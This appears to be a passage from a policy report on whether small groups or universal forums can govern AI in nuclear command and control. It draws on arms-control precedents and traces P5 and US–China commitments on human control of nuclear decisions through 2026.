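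In 1966 Pakistan proposed a conference of states without nuclear weapons to discuss their security and their access to nuclear technology. The Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 1, with the United States and the Soviet Union among 59 abstentions. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, both governments saw the conference as a potential threat to their treaty. When its supporters tried to hold it in March 1968, the superpowers agreed to back it in return for a delay until August. The United States then planned to get the treaty through the Assembly before the conference could make unacceptable demands. This is unusually direct evidence that one forum influenced another, because it comes from the internal records of a government under pressure.

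The Assembly took up the treaty on 24 April 1968. American and Soviet diplomats lobbied widely, but in early May their resolution had no Latin American co-sponsors. Mexico was circulating amendments, and Washington told its embassies in the region that considering any might encourage many more. Mexico agreed to hold back its formal amendments and discuss them privately with the co-chairmen. The UN General Assembly's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) records that the co-chairmen revised the treaty on 31 May, and that Mexico, Colombia, Venezuela and other Latin American states then became co-sponsors.

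The debate also changed the accompanying resolution, which now commended the treaty instead of endorsing it and included new language on access to nuclear energy. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968), Sudan's delegate wanted limits on the nuclear powers' own weapons but supported the treaty anyway, fearing that delay might leave the world with nothing.

On 12 June 1968 the Assembly voted 95 to 4 for the draft treaty, with 21 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). France, India, Brazil and Argentina abstained. The government in Beijing, which did not yet hold China's UN seat, had denounced the draft as American–Soviet collusion. France and China joined only in 1992, more than 20 years later. The group that made the NPT was therefore much smaller than today's P5.

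In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely at the conference that Italy and others had helped to secure. The reviews held every five years also became an occasion for questioning the P5.

### The 1963 test ban leaves out the hardest part

Fallout was the main worry about nuclear tests in the 1950s. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt in 1954, after a large American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By 1958 the health effects of testing were attracting so much attention at the UN that Aiken attached his own proposal to a resolution on suspending tests.

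The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban that year. They soon disagreed about how to check compliance. Instruments outside a country could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government wanted to agree on the treaty first and on checks afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The talks collapsed in 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, and stalled again in 1961. That September, President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere alone.

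On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections and told the British and American negotiators in Moscow that he would allow none. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* quotes the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, who saw "no use arguing" and agreed to consider a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments settled the text by 25 July, signed it on 5 August and opened it to all other states.

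States outside the negotiations changed none of the Limited Test Ban Treaty's wording and could only sign it or stay out. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, 116 countries signed, but France and China did not.

The Moscow talks are probably the best example of a small group working fast. Like the leaders at Copenhagen, the negotiators succeeded by avoiding the hardest issue. As the National Security Archive points out, the treaty made underground tests routine, which helped the superpowers keep developing their weapons. Other countries still benefited, since they had been breathing the fallout. But the treaty probably also made further progress harder, because the remaining tests were out of sight and caused much less public alarm.

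In the treaty's preamble, the three governments said they would seek to end all nuclear tests for all time. Sweden had them repeat this promise in the preamble of the NPT five years later, and supporters of a complete ban could then hold them to it.

### The 1996 test ban moves from one forum to another

Negotiations on that complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, began in earnest in 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a consensus-based successor to the Eighteen-Nation Committee. Non-nuclear states were in an unusually strong position because the P5 wanted them to extend the NPT in 1995. As part of the decision to extend it, the NPT parties called for a test ban no later than 1996. In December 1995 the General Assembly set the same deadline by consensus.

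The P5 dealt largely among themselves with the most sensitive question, which was how small an explosion the treaty should forbid. Some had wanted to allow very small tests. In August 1995 France and the United States backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the other three eventually agreed. The full conference had to settle almost everything else, including inspections and a worldwide network of monitoring stations. In January 1996 the draft still had 1,200 sets of brackets around disputed words and punctuation, according to the Acronym Institute.

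India then blocked the text. UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, an account by the UN's disarmament office, gives two main reasons. The P5 had refused to commit to eliminating their weapons by a fixed date, and the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification, whether or not India wanted to join. India's delegate, Prakash Shah, argued that the draft was mainly another way to stop more countries from getting the bomb (United Nations, 1996). This was a fair description of one of the treaty's purposes, and India tested nuclear weapons two years later.

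Under the consensus rule, India could also stop the conference from sending the draft to the General Assembly in New York. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, complained that India had gone beyond its right to disagree, according to a United Nations report of his press conference. On 22 August Australia submitted the identical text directly to the Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly adopted it within three weeks by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

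The move saved the treaty but did not bring it into force. Before the treaty can take effect, 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify it. China, Russia and the United Kingdom had pressed for a clause that would cover India, Israel and Pakistan. At the end of 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified. Russia had just withdrawn its ratification. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt the text over India's objection, but it could not override the ratification requirement, which lets any of the 44 states, including India and the United States, block entry into force.

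The treaty has still had some effect. China and France stopped testing in 1996, and in the following 25 years only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have exploded nuclear devices. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, because the main powers already had extensive test data and could rely on computer simulations.

The Australian move, which supporters of a General Assembly route for AI in NC3 might see as a model, had the backing of the P5, who had helped write the 1996 treaty and all voted for it. Australia therefore only had to get around one opponent, which had used the consensus rule to block the treaty. Mexico's resolution had no such backing, and no other forum had already agreed on a text that the General Assembly could adopt.

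### The Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves the buyers out

India had already unsettled the nuclear powers in May 1974, when it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied. The NPT required suppliers to attach safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment. But the treaty did not list the equipment, and France, a major exporter, was not a party. A committee of suppliers had been drawing up a list in Vienna since 1971, also without France.

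The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* describes how Kissinger, the US secretary of state, authorised secret talks on stricter rules. France had doubts about the project and joined after receiving assurances. According to the Wilson Center, the seven founding governments were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They first met as a group in London in 1975, with no buyers taking part, and published their guidelines through the IAEA in 1978.

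The guidelines went beyond the earlier list by covering technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, the two ways of making material for a bomb. They also restricted the resale of nuclear goods to third countries, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains. The group did not meet again until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived it. Its members now normally supply a buyer only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

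Unlike the universal treaty, the group put France and the Soviet Union under the same export rules as their competitors, so none of them could easily win a contract by asking fewer questions. It had grown to 48 members by 2023, according to the European Leadership Network (2023). Naím recommends this pattern, in which a small group agrees on rules and then admits more members.

But the buyers had bargained for Article IV only a few years before the suppliers began to narrow it. A government that had given up nuclear weapons in return for the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology could reasonably feel cheated when a private club decided which technology was too dangerous to sell. Many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America came to see the group as closed to all but industrialised states. The European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* says some of their complaints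 are mistaken, such as the claim that members give one another preferential treatment, but warns that the group's poor reputation makes it harder to persuade other exporters to follow its rules. This matters because many states outside the group can now export such goods.

In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India had never joined the NPT, and the group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. States outside the group had no vote on the exemption, even if they had kept their NPT commitments for decades.

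### Why software is harder to govern than tests and exports

All these agreements depended heavily on what outsiders could see. The 1963 treaty covered the tests that other countries could detect and left out underground tests, which they might miss. In 1967, Sweden argued that its methods would mistake an earthquake for an underground test only once in 15 or more years, but the United States still insisted on some inspections. American officials disagreed among themselves that year about how to verify limits on missiles. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was willing to rely on US intelligence to check Soviet compliance, but the military chiefs would consider this only for missiles at fixed sites on land. Outsiders can check nuclear exports by more ordinary means, because reactor parts have to pass through ports and IAEA inspectors can count fuel rods and measure uranium.

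The solution of 1963, when negotiators banned what they could observe and postponed the rest, is hard to copy for AI. Satellites cannot photograph the software in a warning centre, and the same computers can run with or without an AI model. If a government did allow an inspection, technicians could replace the model within hours afterwards. Even the narrowest promise, that a human will decide on nuclear use, gives other states almost nothing to observe in peacetime.

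A defender of the precedents could answer that the nuclear powers have always made some promises that nobody checks. The NPT requires safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. The Soviet Union refused them on its own territory, and the United States and the United Kingdom offered to open only facilities without direct importance for national security. No inspector verifies that the P5 keep their Article I promise not to give away nuclear weapons, but they have had their own reason to keep it, because a state that hands over a bomb also loses control of how it is used. A promise about AI in NC3 could last for the same reason if governments came to believe that automating a warning system endangered them more than it endangered their enemies. It would be much weaker if they thought automation gave them an advantage.

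The other difference is bargaining power. In 1968 the superpowers wanted the non-nuclear states to promise not to build the bomb, and offered Articles IV and VI in return. In 1975 the suppliers had technology that other countries wanted to buy. A rule on NC3 would apply almost entirely to the nuclear-armed states, which can change their own software without anyone else's signature. A few allies, such as Canada and Denmark, have some influence through their part in early warning, but most countries have none.

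Most non-nuclear-weapon states' remaining leverage is their support for the NPT, which the P5 want to preserve. They used it successfully in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending and the P5 needed their votes to extend it. Because the extension was indefinite, they cannot use that deadline again. They could threaten to leave the treaty, but this would conflict with their aim of making nuclear war less likely, and few governments would want their neighbours to do the same.

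## Talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states

The P5's wish to preserve the NPT also brings them together. In February 2008 Britain's defence secretary proposed a conference of the five on building confidence, and they held it in London in September 2009, eight months before an NPT review. They have kept meeting since, in what diplomats call the P5 process, and take turns as chair, according to King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A small-group agreement on AI in NC3 would most naturally come from these meetings, but the five have not produced one.

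### What the five have agreed

The early conferences dealt with practical matters, according to the joint statements that King's College London reprints. In Paris in 2011, the five states set up a working group to write a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which they planned to finish for the 2015 NPT review. In Washington in 2012, the Americans showed the other delegations the centre that handles US notifications under arms control agreements. In Geneva in 2013, American and Russian officials briefed the others on how New START was working.

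These talks did not limit any state's weapons. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah describes the process as a forum for consultation that was not designed for negotiation.

The five states issued joint positions regularly until 2016 but have rarely done so since. In their most recent joint statement, on 3 January 2022, their leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. The leaders also promised to strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Those measures could cover a faulty warning system, but the statement did not mention AI.

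The timing suggests that the NPT had some influence on the five. According to Shah, they traditionally publish a joint statement before each NPT review, and the next review was due to open that same week until the pandemic delayed it to August. The review gave them a deadline for having something to show the treaty's other members.

Seven weeks after the statement, Russia invaded Ukraine. The Western members have since broadly refused to treat Russia as a normal partner, and Britain has been cautious about sending more senior officials to P5 meetings. The meetings have continued at a lower level, and the governments have published short accounts of them.

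| Date | Place | Chair | Topics made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Riyadh | Russia | None |
| July 2024 | Geneva | Russia | None |
| December 2024 | Dubai | China | Nuclear doctrines |
| Two meetings from September 2025, the later one in December | Not given | United Kingdom | Nuclear doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce risk |

The five states also held five working-level meetings in the year before December 2023, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023). Shah describes their exchanges on doctrine as formal presentations that hardly test how one state might misread another. In discussing risk, the five have mostly listed their concerns. Russia and, to a lesser extent, China have resisted new measures, though in the months before April 2026 both became more willing to discuss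 specific ones.

### China suggests adding AI

The day after the January 2022 statement, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, proposed widening the P5 process to include "outer space, missile defense, even AI and other emerging technologies", according to The Japan Times. China has long wanted limits on American missile defences, so the United States would probably have had to argue about those in order to talk about AI.

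China took over the chair in 2024 but mentioned only doctrines in its notice of the Dubai meeting. Officials may have discussed AI there without saying so. Still, Shah wrote in April 2026 that the five had no structured discussion of how AI was changing relations among nuclear-armed states, and urged Britain to arrange one.

Britain chaired the process from September 2025, including during the NPT review conference of April and May 2026. In its statement to the conference, *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, the UK government said it had used its meetings to promote practical measures to reduce risk. It also supported an American proposal for multilateral talks on strategic stability, meaning conditions in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first.

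The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (P5) almost certainly issued nothing jointly on AI before or during the 2026 NPT Review Conference. In April, King's College London still listed their January 2022 statement as their last. In June, Britain's disarmament ambassador, David Riley, told the All-Party Parliamentary Forum on Global Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control about the United Kingdom's contributions to the conference, including working papers, side events and its leadership of the P5 process. The forum's summary, *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), mentions neither a joint P5 statement nor AI. The divisions at the conference also split the P5, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

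France took over the chair in September 2026, according to a British–French statement reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad.

### What three of the five promised in 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a commitment on human control without China and Russia. On 29 July 2022, just before the delayed NPT review conference, they submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for nuclear weapon states*, in which they promised to keep humans in control and involved "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) identifies this working paper as the source of their commitment.

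The promise covers the decision itself and critical steps before and after it. "Employment" means using the weapons, so software that schedules repairs or trains crews is probably not covered. The P3 also did not exclude AI from any task.

The paper's title suggests that the three allies wanted Russia and China to accept the same standard, but neither has done so. China's November 2024 pledge with the United States covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has separately argued that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to attack each other's strategic forces. This concern differs from the P3's and fits China's fear that AI could help an enemy find and destroy its missiles.

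Of the five states, Russia has said the least. Saltini had found no similar Russian statement as of February 2025, and Su and colleagues found no clear official position eight months later. Russian experts broadly agree that humans should decide on nuclear use, but their agreement does not commit the government.

### How the five see AI in nuclear command

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a European Leadership Network study funded by the US State Department, is the fullest comparison of the five states' views. Most published work on the subject concerned the United States, so the network commissioned surveys of sources on China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The researchers who wrote the surveys compared their findings at one workshop. At a second, experts from all five countries played two crisis exercises exploring what might happen if one side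 believed its adversary had put AI into NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools.

The study found that all five states expect AI to help with early warning, intelligence, decision support and secure communications. All recognise that operators might trust false or corrupted data, and each worries that a rival will adopt advanced AI first. None appears to accept full automation of nuclear decisions. The table shows how the five differed in late 2023.

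| State | Official position on human control | Particular interest or worry |
|---|---|---|
| China | Stressed the human role in using weapons, but did not address AI in nuclear systems | AI could help an enemy to destroy its means of retaliation |
| France | Humans will always have a role in nuclear decisions | Other nuclear powers may rely too much on AI |
| Russia | Unclear | Keeping command links working after an attack |
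| United Kingdom | Humans will always control its nuclear weapons | Adversaries may use AI unethically |
| United States | A human in the loop for critical decisions | Giving leaders more time and sending orders faster |

Some of these differences come from nuclear doctrine. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so Saltini expects it to value AI mainly for detecting an attack and making sure it can retaliate. Russia treats an attack on its command system as possible grounds for nuclear use, and some Russian experts have discussed using AI to send launch orders semi-automatically. The US–China formula would allow this, as long as a person had made the decision to launch. France has had little public debate on the subject, partly because its experts consider the technology immature and partly because French discussion of nuclear deterrence is traditionally conservative.

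The evidence that the five states all reject full automation is weaker than it looks, because Saltini inferred their agreement partly from general statements about weapons and, for China and Russia, from what experts and some military officers had written. Governments that reject a fully automatic launch may still disagree about all lesser uses of automation.

Saltini's main recommendation was that the five stop putting the riskiest models, including large language models, into the most dangerous parts of NC3. To decide which uses to cover, they would consider the model's reliability, its task and how independently it worked. Saltini rated monitoring equipment as a low-impact task, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting responses in a crisis as high and autonomous retaliation as very high. These ratings are more precise than the P3's "critical". But this moratorium would last until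 such models were entirely interpretable, meaning people could fully follow how they reach their outputs, and nobody knows when that will happen.

### Experts meet where officials do not

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, have brought together experts from the five countries since 2022. Their Normandy P5 Initiative had included four roundtables by the end of 2024, along with online meetings and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). The participants do not negotiate for their governments, and the organisers write the summaries without asking everyone to agree to them.

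In December 2023 the experts asked the five nuclear-weapon states to put AI on their official agenda, initially at working level. They also proposed a joint declaration, which the UN Security Council could endorse, that a human would always remain in the loop for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Six months later, they reported that the P5 had been unable to agree on even a general declaration of human responsibility for nuclear decisions. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the governments were reluctant to discuss the subject because they wanted to protect secrets and were competing with each other. Some also thought the technology too immature to matter, and some denied that there was any risk.

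The experts still thought the five states could agree on a declaration if they kept it separate from their other disputes. Many of them also said that governments could not discuss AI in NC3 without discussing cyber and space security. Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different tasks. The five could declare who decides on nuclear use without addressing cyber or space security, whereas a serious discussion of early warning has to include the satellites that provide the data and the hackers who might corrupt it.

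The summary's claim that the five had already made such statements, individually or as the P3, is too optimistic. Saltini found nothing comparable from Russia, and China's joint pledge with the United States came five months after the meeting.

By December 2024 the experts were discussing more detailed rules, and the two organisers described the result differently. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts said that neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, should not be used in any military system, especially nuclear ones. The Strategic Foresight Group's account allows for probabilistic AI, which would include neural networks, in threat detection if another source of information is available for comparison. If the organisers of a friendly meeting described its conclusions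 differently, five governments would probably find it much harder to agree on a text.

The experts also suggested adding AI terms to the P5's glossary. This could help settle what counts as AI, but the five states took about four years to write the first glossary, when relations among them were much better.

There is little sign that these meetings have changed the official talks. More than two years after the experts asked for AI to be put on the agenda, Shah still saw no structured discussion of it. Shah also warned the five states not to assume that the findings of unofficial dialogues reach the officials who need them.

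### Four nuclear-armed states outside the group

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not part of the P5 process because its membership follows the NPT, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Inviting them would look like a reward for staying out of the treaty or, in North Korea's case, for announcing its withdrawal. At their first conference, the P5 did no more than call on states outside the NPT to work towards disarmament as well.

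The four nuclear-armed states outside the P5 hold only a small share of the 12,241 warheads that SIPRI counted in January 2025, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports. But a false alarm arises between particular adversaries, and the P5 account for only 10 of the 36 possible pairs of nuclear-armed states. Many of the other 26 pairs hardly matter, since few people expect a nuclear crisis between, for example, the United Kingdom and India. But they include India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea. Neither India nor Pakistan belonged to the P5 process when India's missiles left Pakistan less than a minute to judge whether they were nuclear.

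India has since said publicly that it supports the principle that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons (News India Times, 2026). Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, stated this position to the General Assembly's First Committee on 19 October 2026 and said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions".

This appears to be a new commitment, since Su and colleagues had found no clear Indian position a year earlier. It is also as narrow as China's. Tewari offered to turn some Indian promises into multilateral legal arrangements, but the fuller quotation in The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* shows that the offer covered India's promises not to use nuclear weapons first or against states without them, and did not extend to human control.

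India spoke in the committee that had voted the year before on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, so the debate there may have encouraged it to state a position. But India's quoted remarks do not mention the resolution, and their wording is closer to the 2024 US–China statement.

| State | In the P5 process? | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Covers actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
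| China | Yes | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Yes | No clear position by October 2025 |
| Pakistan | No | Endorsed the P3's wording at the 2024 military AI summit |
| India | No | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Israel, North Korea | No | No clear position by October 2025; both voted against the UN resolution that year |

Pakistan has thus endorsed a broader standard than China, and India has said more than Russia. But expanding the group from five to nine would not necessarily help. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly send officials to discuss their command, and Russia's silence would remain an obstacle to any joint text.

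A government can make a declaration about the launch decision on its own, because it need not reveal anything about its systems. India has done this in the First Committee, and there is little reason to ask only the P5 to do the same. Discussions of how warning software might fail are better suited to the P5, or to pairs of rivals such as India and Pakistan, because participants would have to trust each other with sensitive information.

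## Agreements between the United States and China

In mid-2024, experts from the P5 countries reported that the five could not agree on even a general declaration of human responsibility for nuclear decisions. A few months later, two of them, the United States and China, made a similar statement. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

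### How the two presidents reached the 2024 statement

China had long resisted discussing nuclear arms, and American officials had pressed it for months to do so. The two governments briefly resumed official talks in November 2023, but these stalled, and a senior American official complained publicly about China's response, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's smaller arsenal partly explains its reluctance. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads, while the United States and Russia each deployed more than 1,700. China has long said that those two countries should make deep cuts before it accepts any limits.

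AI was a less awkward subject, and in May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on it, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions. The two governments also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. The White House's summary of the Lima meeting described the leaders' agreements on AI as building on both the talks and the resolutions. This is only weak evidence that a broad forum helped a narrow one, because the resolutions dealt with civilian AI and governments like to mention recent successes in such summaries.

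The timing probably mattered too, because Donald Trump had won the US presidential election 11 days earlier and Biden was unlikely to get another chance to obtain a promise from Xi in person. Asia Financial reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting repeated the point about nuclear weapons, so both governments had put it in writing.

### What the sentence covers

Unlike the P3's 2022 statement, Biden and Xi's sentence does not cover early warning or sending the order. The P3 also promised to keep humans in control, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control without saying who had to ensure it. The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything.

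The sentence does not specify how much the person deciding must know or how much time they must have, so a president with six minutes to choose and only one option on the screen would satisfy it.

The sentence has the advantage of not mentioning AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. Read literally, it therefore rules out a decision by any machine, including older rule-based systems, and nobody has to define AI first.

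The sentence also leaves out China's main worry, which is that American commanders could use AI to find Chinese missiles and destroy them with conventional weapons. Such an attack would not require anyone to decide to use a nuclear weapon. The readout's only other passage on military AI is a call to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague for either government to accuse the other of breaking.

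The two presidents attached no definition, working group or timetable to the sentence. In the same readout, the White House listed several channels between the two militaries, including defence policy talks and contacts between regional commanders, but did not assign the subject to any of them.

Still, this was a new joint position for China. The General Assembly cited the statement in its December 2025 resolution, although China abstained from the vote.

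### A dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026

According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the two governments were planning their first official dialogue on AI since Trump took office in January 2025. The Geneva talks therefore had no official successor for at least the first 18 months of his term.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September. Before the September summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met a Chinese counterpart in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI problems. On the day of the summit, however, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Xi then called in a White House speech for AI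 development to remain under human control.

The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' published accounts of the agreement. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or human control.

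The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. China's foreign ministry kept its own term but said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two governments can easily publish separate versions with different terms, whereas a conference drafting a single text might have spent days agreeing on one. But the difference could cause trouble later if officials have to decide whether an old warning program counts as super intelligence.

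Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly gave civilian examples. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

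The channel could help most with NC3 in Sisson's case. If an American warning program mistook a satellite launch for an attack and US bomber crews went on alert, Chinese intelligence would see the crews preparing but not the reason for it. A prompt message admitting the mistake could stop China from responding with its own alert. But American officials would have to reveal a weakness in their warning system, and Chinese officials would have to believe them. The channel would also need staff who understood nuclear operations, and so far the most visible American negotiator has been the Treasury secretary, Bessent. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command of the technology (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), but the published extracts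 do not mention nuclear systems.

The two governments also disagree about what their talks are for. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In October, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China presents the dialogue as a first step towards wider rules, which is roughly what advocates of small groups recommend, but Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

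### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

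Trump described something broader and vaguer. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". It also quotes him telling a White House press conference on 20 November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say in these remarks what the guardrails were or whether they applied to the armed forces.

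In China's account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports this remark but mentions no agreement on military or nuclear uses. The Chinese readout also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

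VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Bessent was in the room when the meeting opened and had little reason to invent it. But his account is weak evidence of what China accepted, because the understanding was oral and only the US has described it in public.

| | P3, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026, according to Bessent |
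|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Joint working paper | Both governments' summaries of the meeting | Television interview |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control | Human involvement, since a launch is surely a major military action |
| Warning and advice | Human control and involvement in critical actions | Not covered | Unclear |
| Sending the order | Human control and involvement in critical actions | Not covered | Unclear |
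| Conventional operations | Not covered | A call for prudence | Human involvement, at least in major ones |

Bessent's version covers conventional war, which the two earlier ones largely leave out. This could matter for China's fear of a conventional attack on its missiles. But a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it, as when an officer approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds without checking any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must keep. Liao also thought that specialists had not yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to define those decisions.

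### What two states gained by negotiating alone

The two governments moved quickly, issuing the Lima statement six months after the Geneva talks. In September 2026, Bessent announced the American proposal for a notification mechanism on a Monday, and by that Saturday the two countries had published their agreement to create a channel. Both governments refused to sign the 2026 summit text on military AI, so their bilateral talks have produced commitments that a larger meeting did not.

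The two governments reached agreement quickly partly because they agreed on so little. The United States already required a human in the loop for critical nuclear actions, and there is no sign that China had to change its practice either. As in the 1963 test-ban talks, the negotiators left out the difficult issues. The incident channel will also be harder to run than it was to announce. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

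TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding from the 2026 talks would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. In principle, two states could work out such details more easily than 193. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in a panel discussion reported by VOA that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, though he still thought a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

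A greater weakness is that the agreement may not last. Biden agreed to the 2024 sentence two months before leaving office, in a form that did not bind Trump. Neither the September passages on AI nor the leaders' declaration in Shenzhen repeats it. A principle can outlast the leaders who first agree on it only if officials keep putting it into new texts, as governments still do with the 1985 sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won. The Shenzhen meeting relied heavily on personal ties, with Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

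The talks also depend on the rest of the relationship. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and at the meeting Xi warned Trump about Taiwan. If either dispute gets worse, either government can cancel the AI dialogue, and no third country takes part that could continue it. Triolo thought the incident channel could remain useful in such periods if both sides protected each other's sensitive information. This would be valuable because a hotline matters most when other talks have stopped.

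### Russia's absence from the AI agreements

Leaving Russia out may have made the 2024 statement possible, since France and the United Kingdom had already promised more than Biden and Xi did. But the United States and China together hold a little under half of the world's nuclear warheads, while Russia alone has more than 5,000. A Russian false alarm would threaten the United States, and probably much of Europe, regardless of what China had agreed to.

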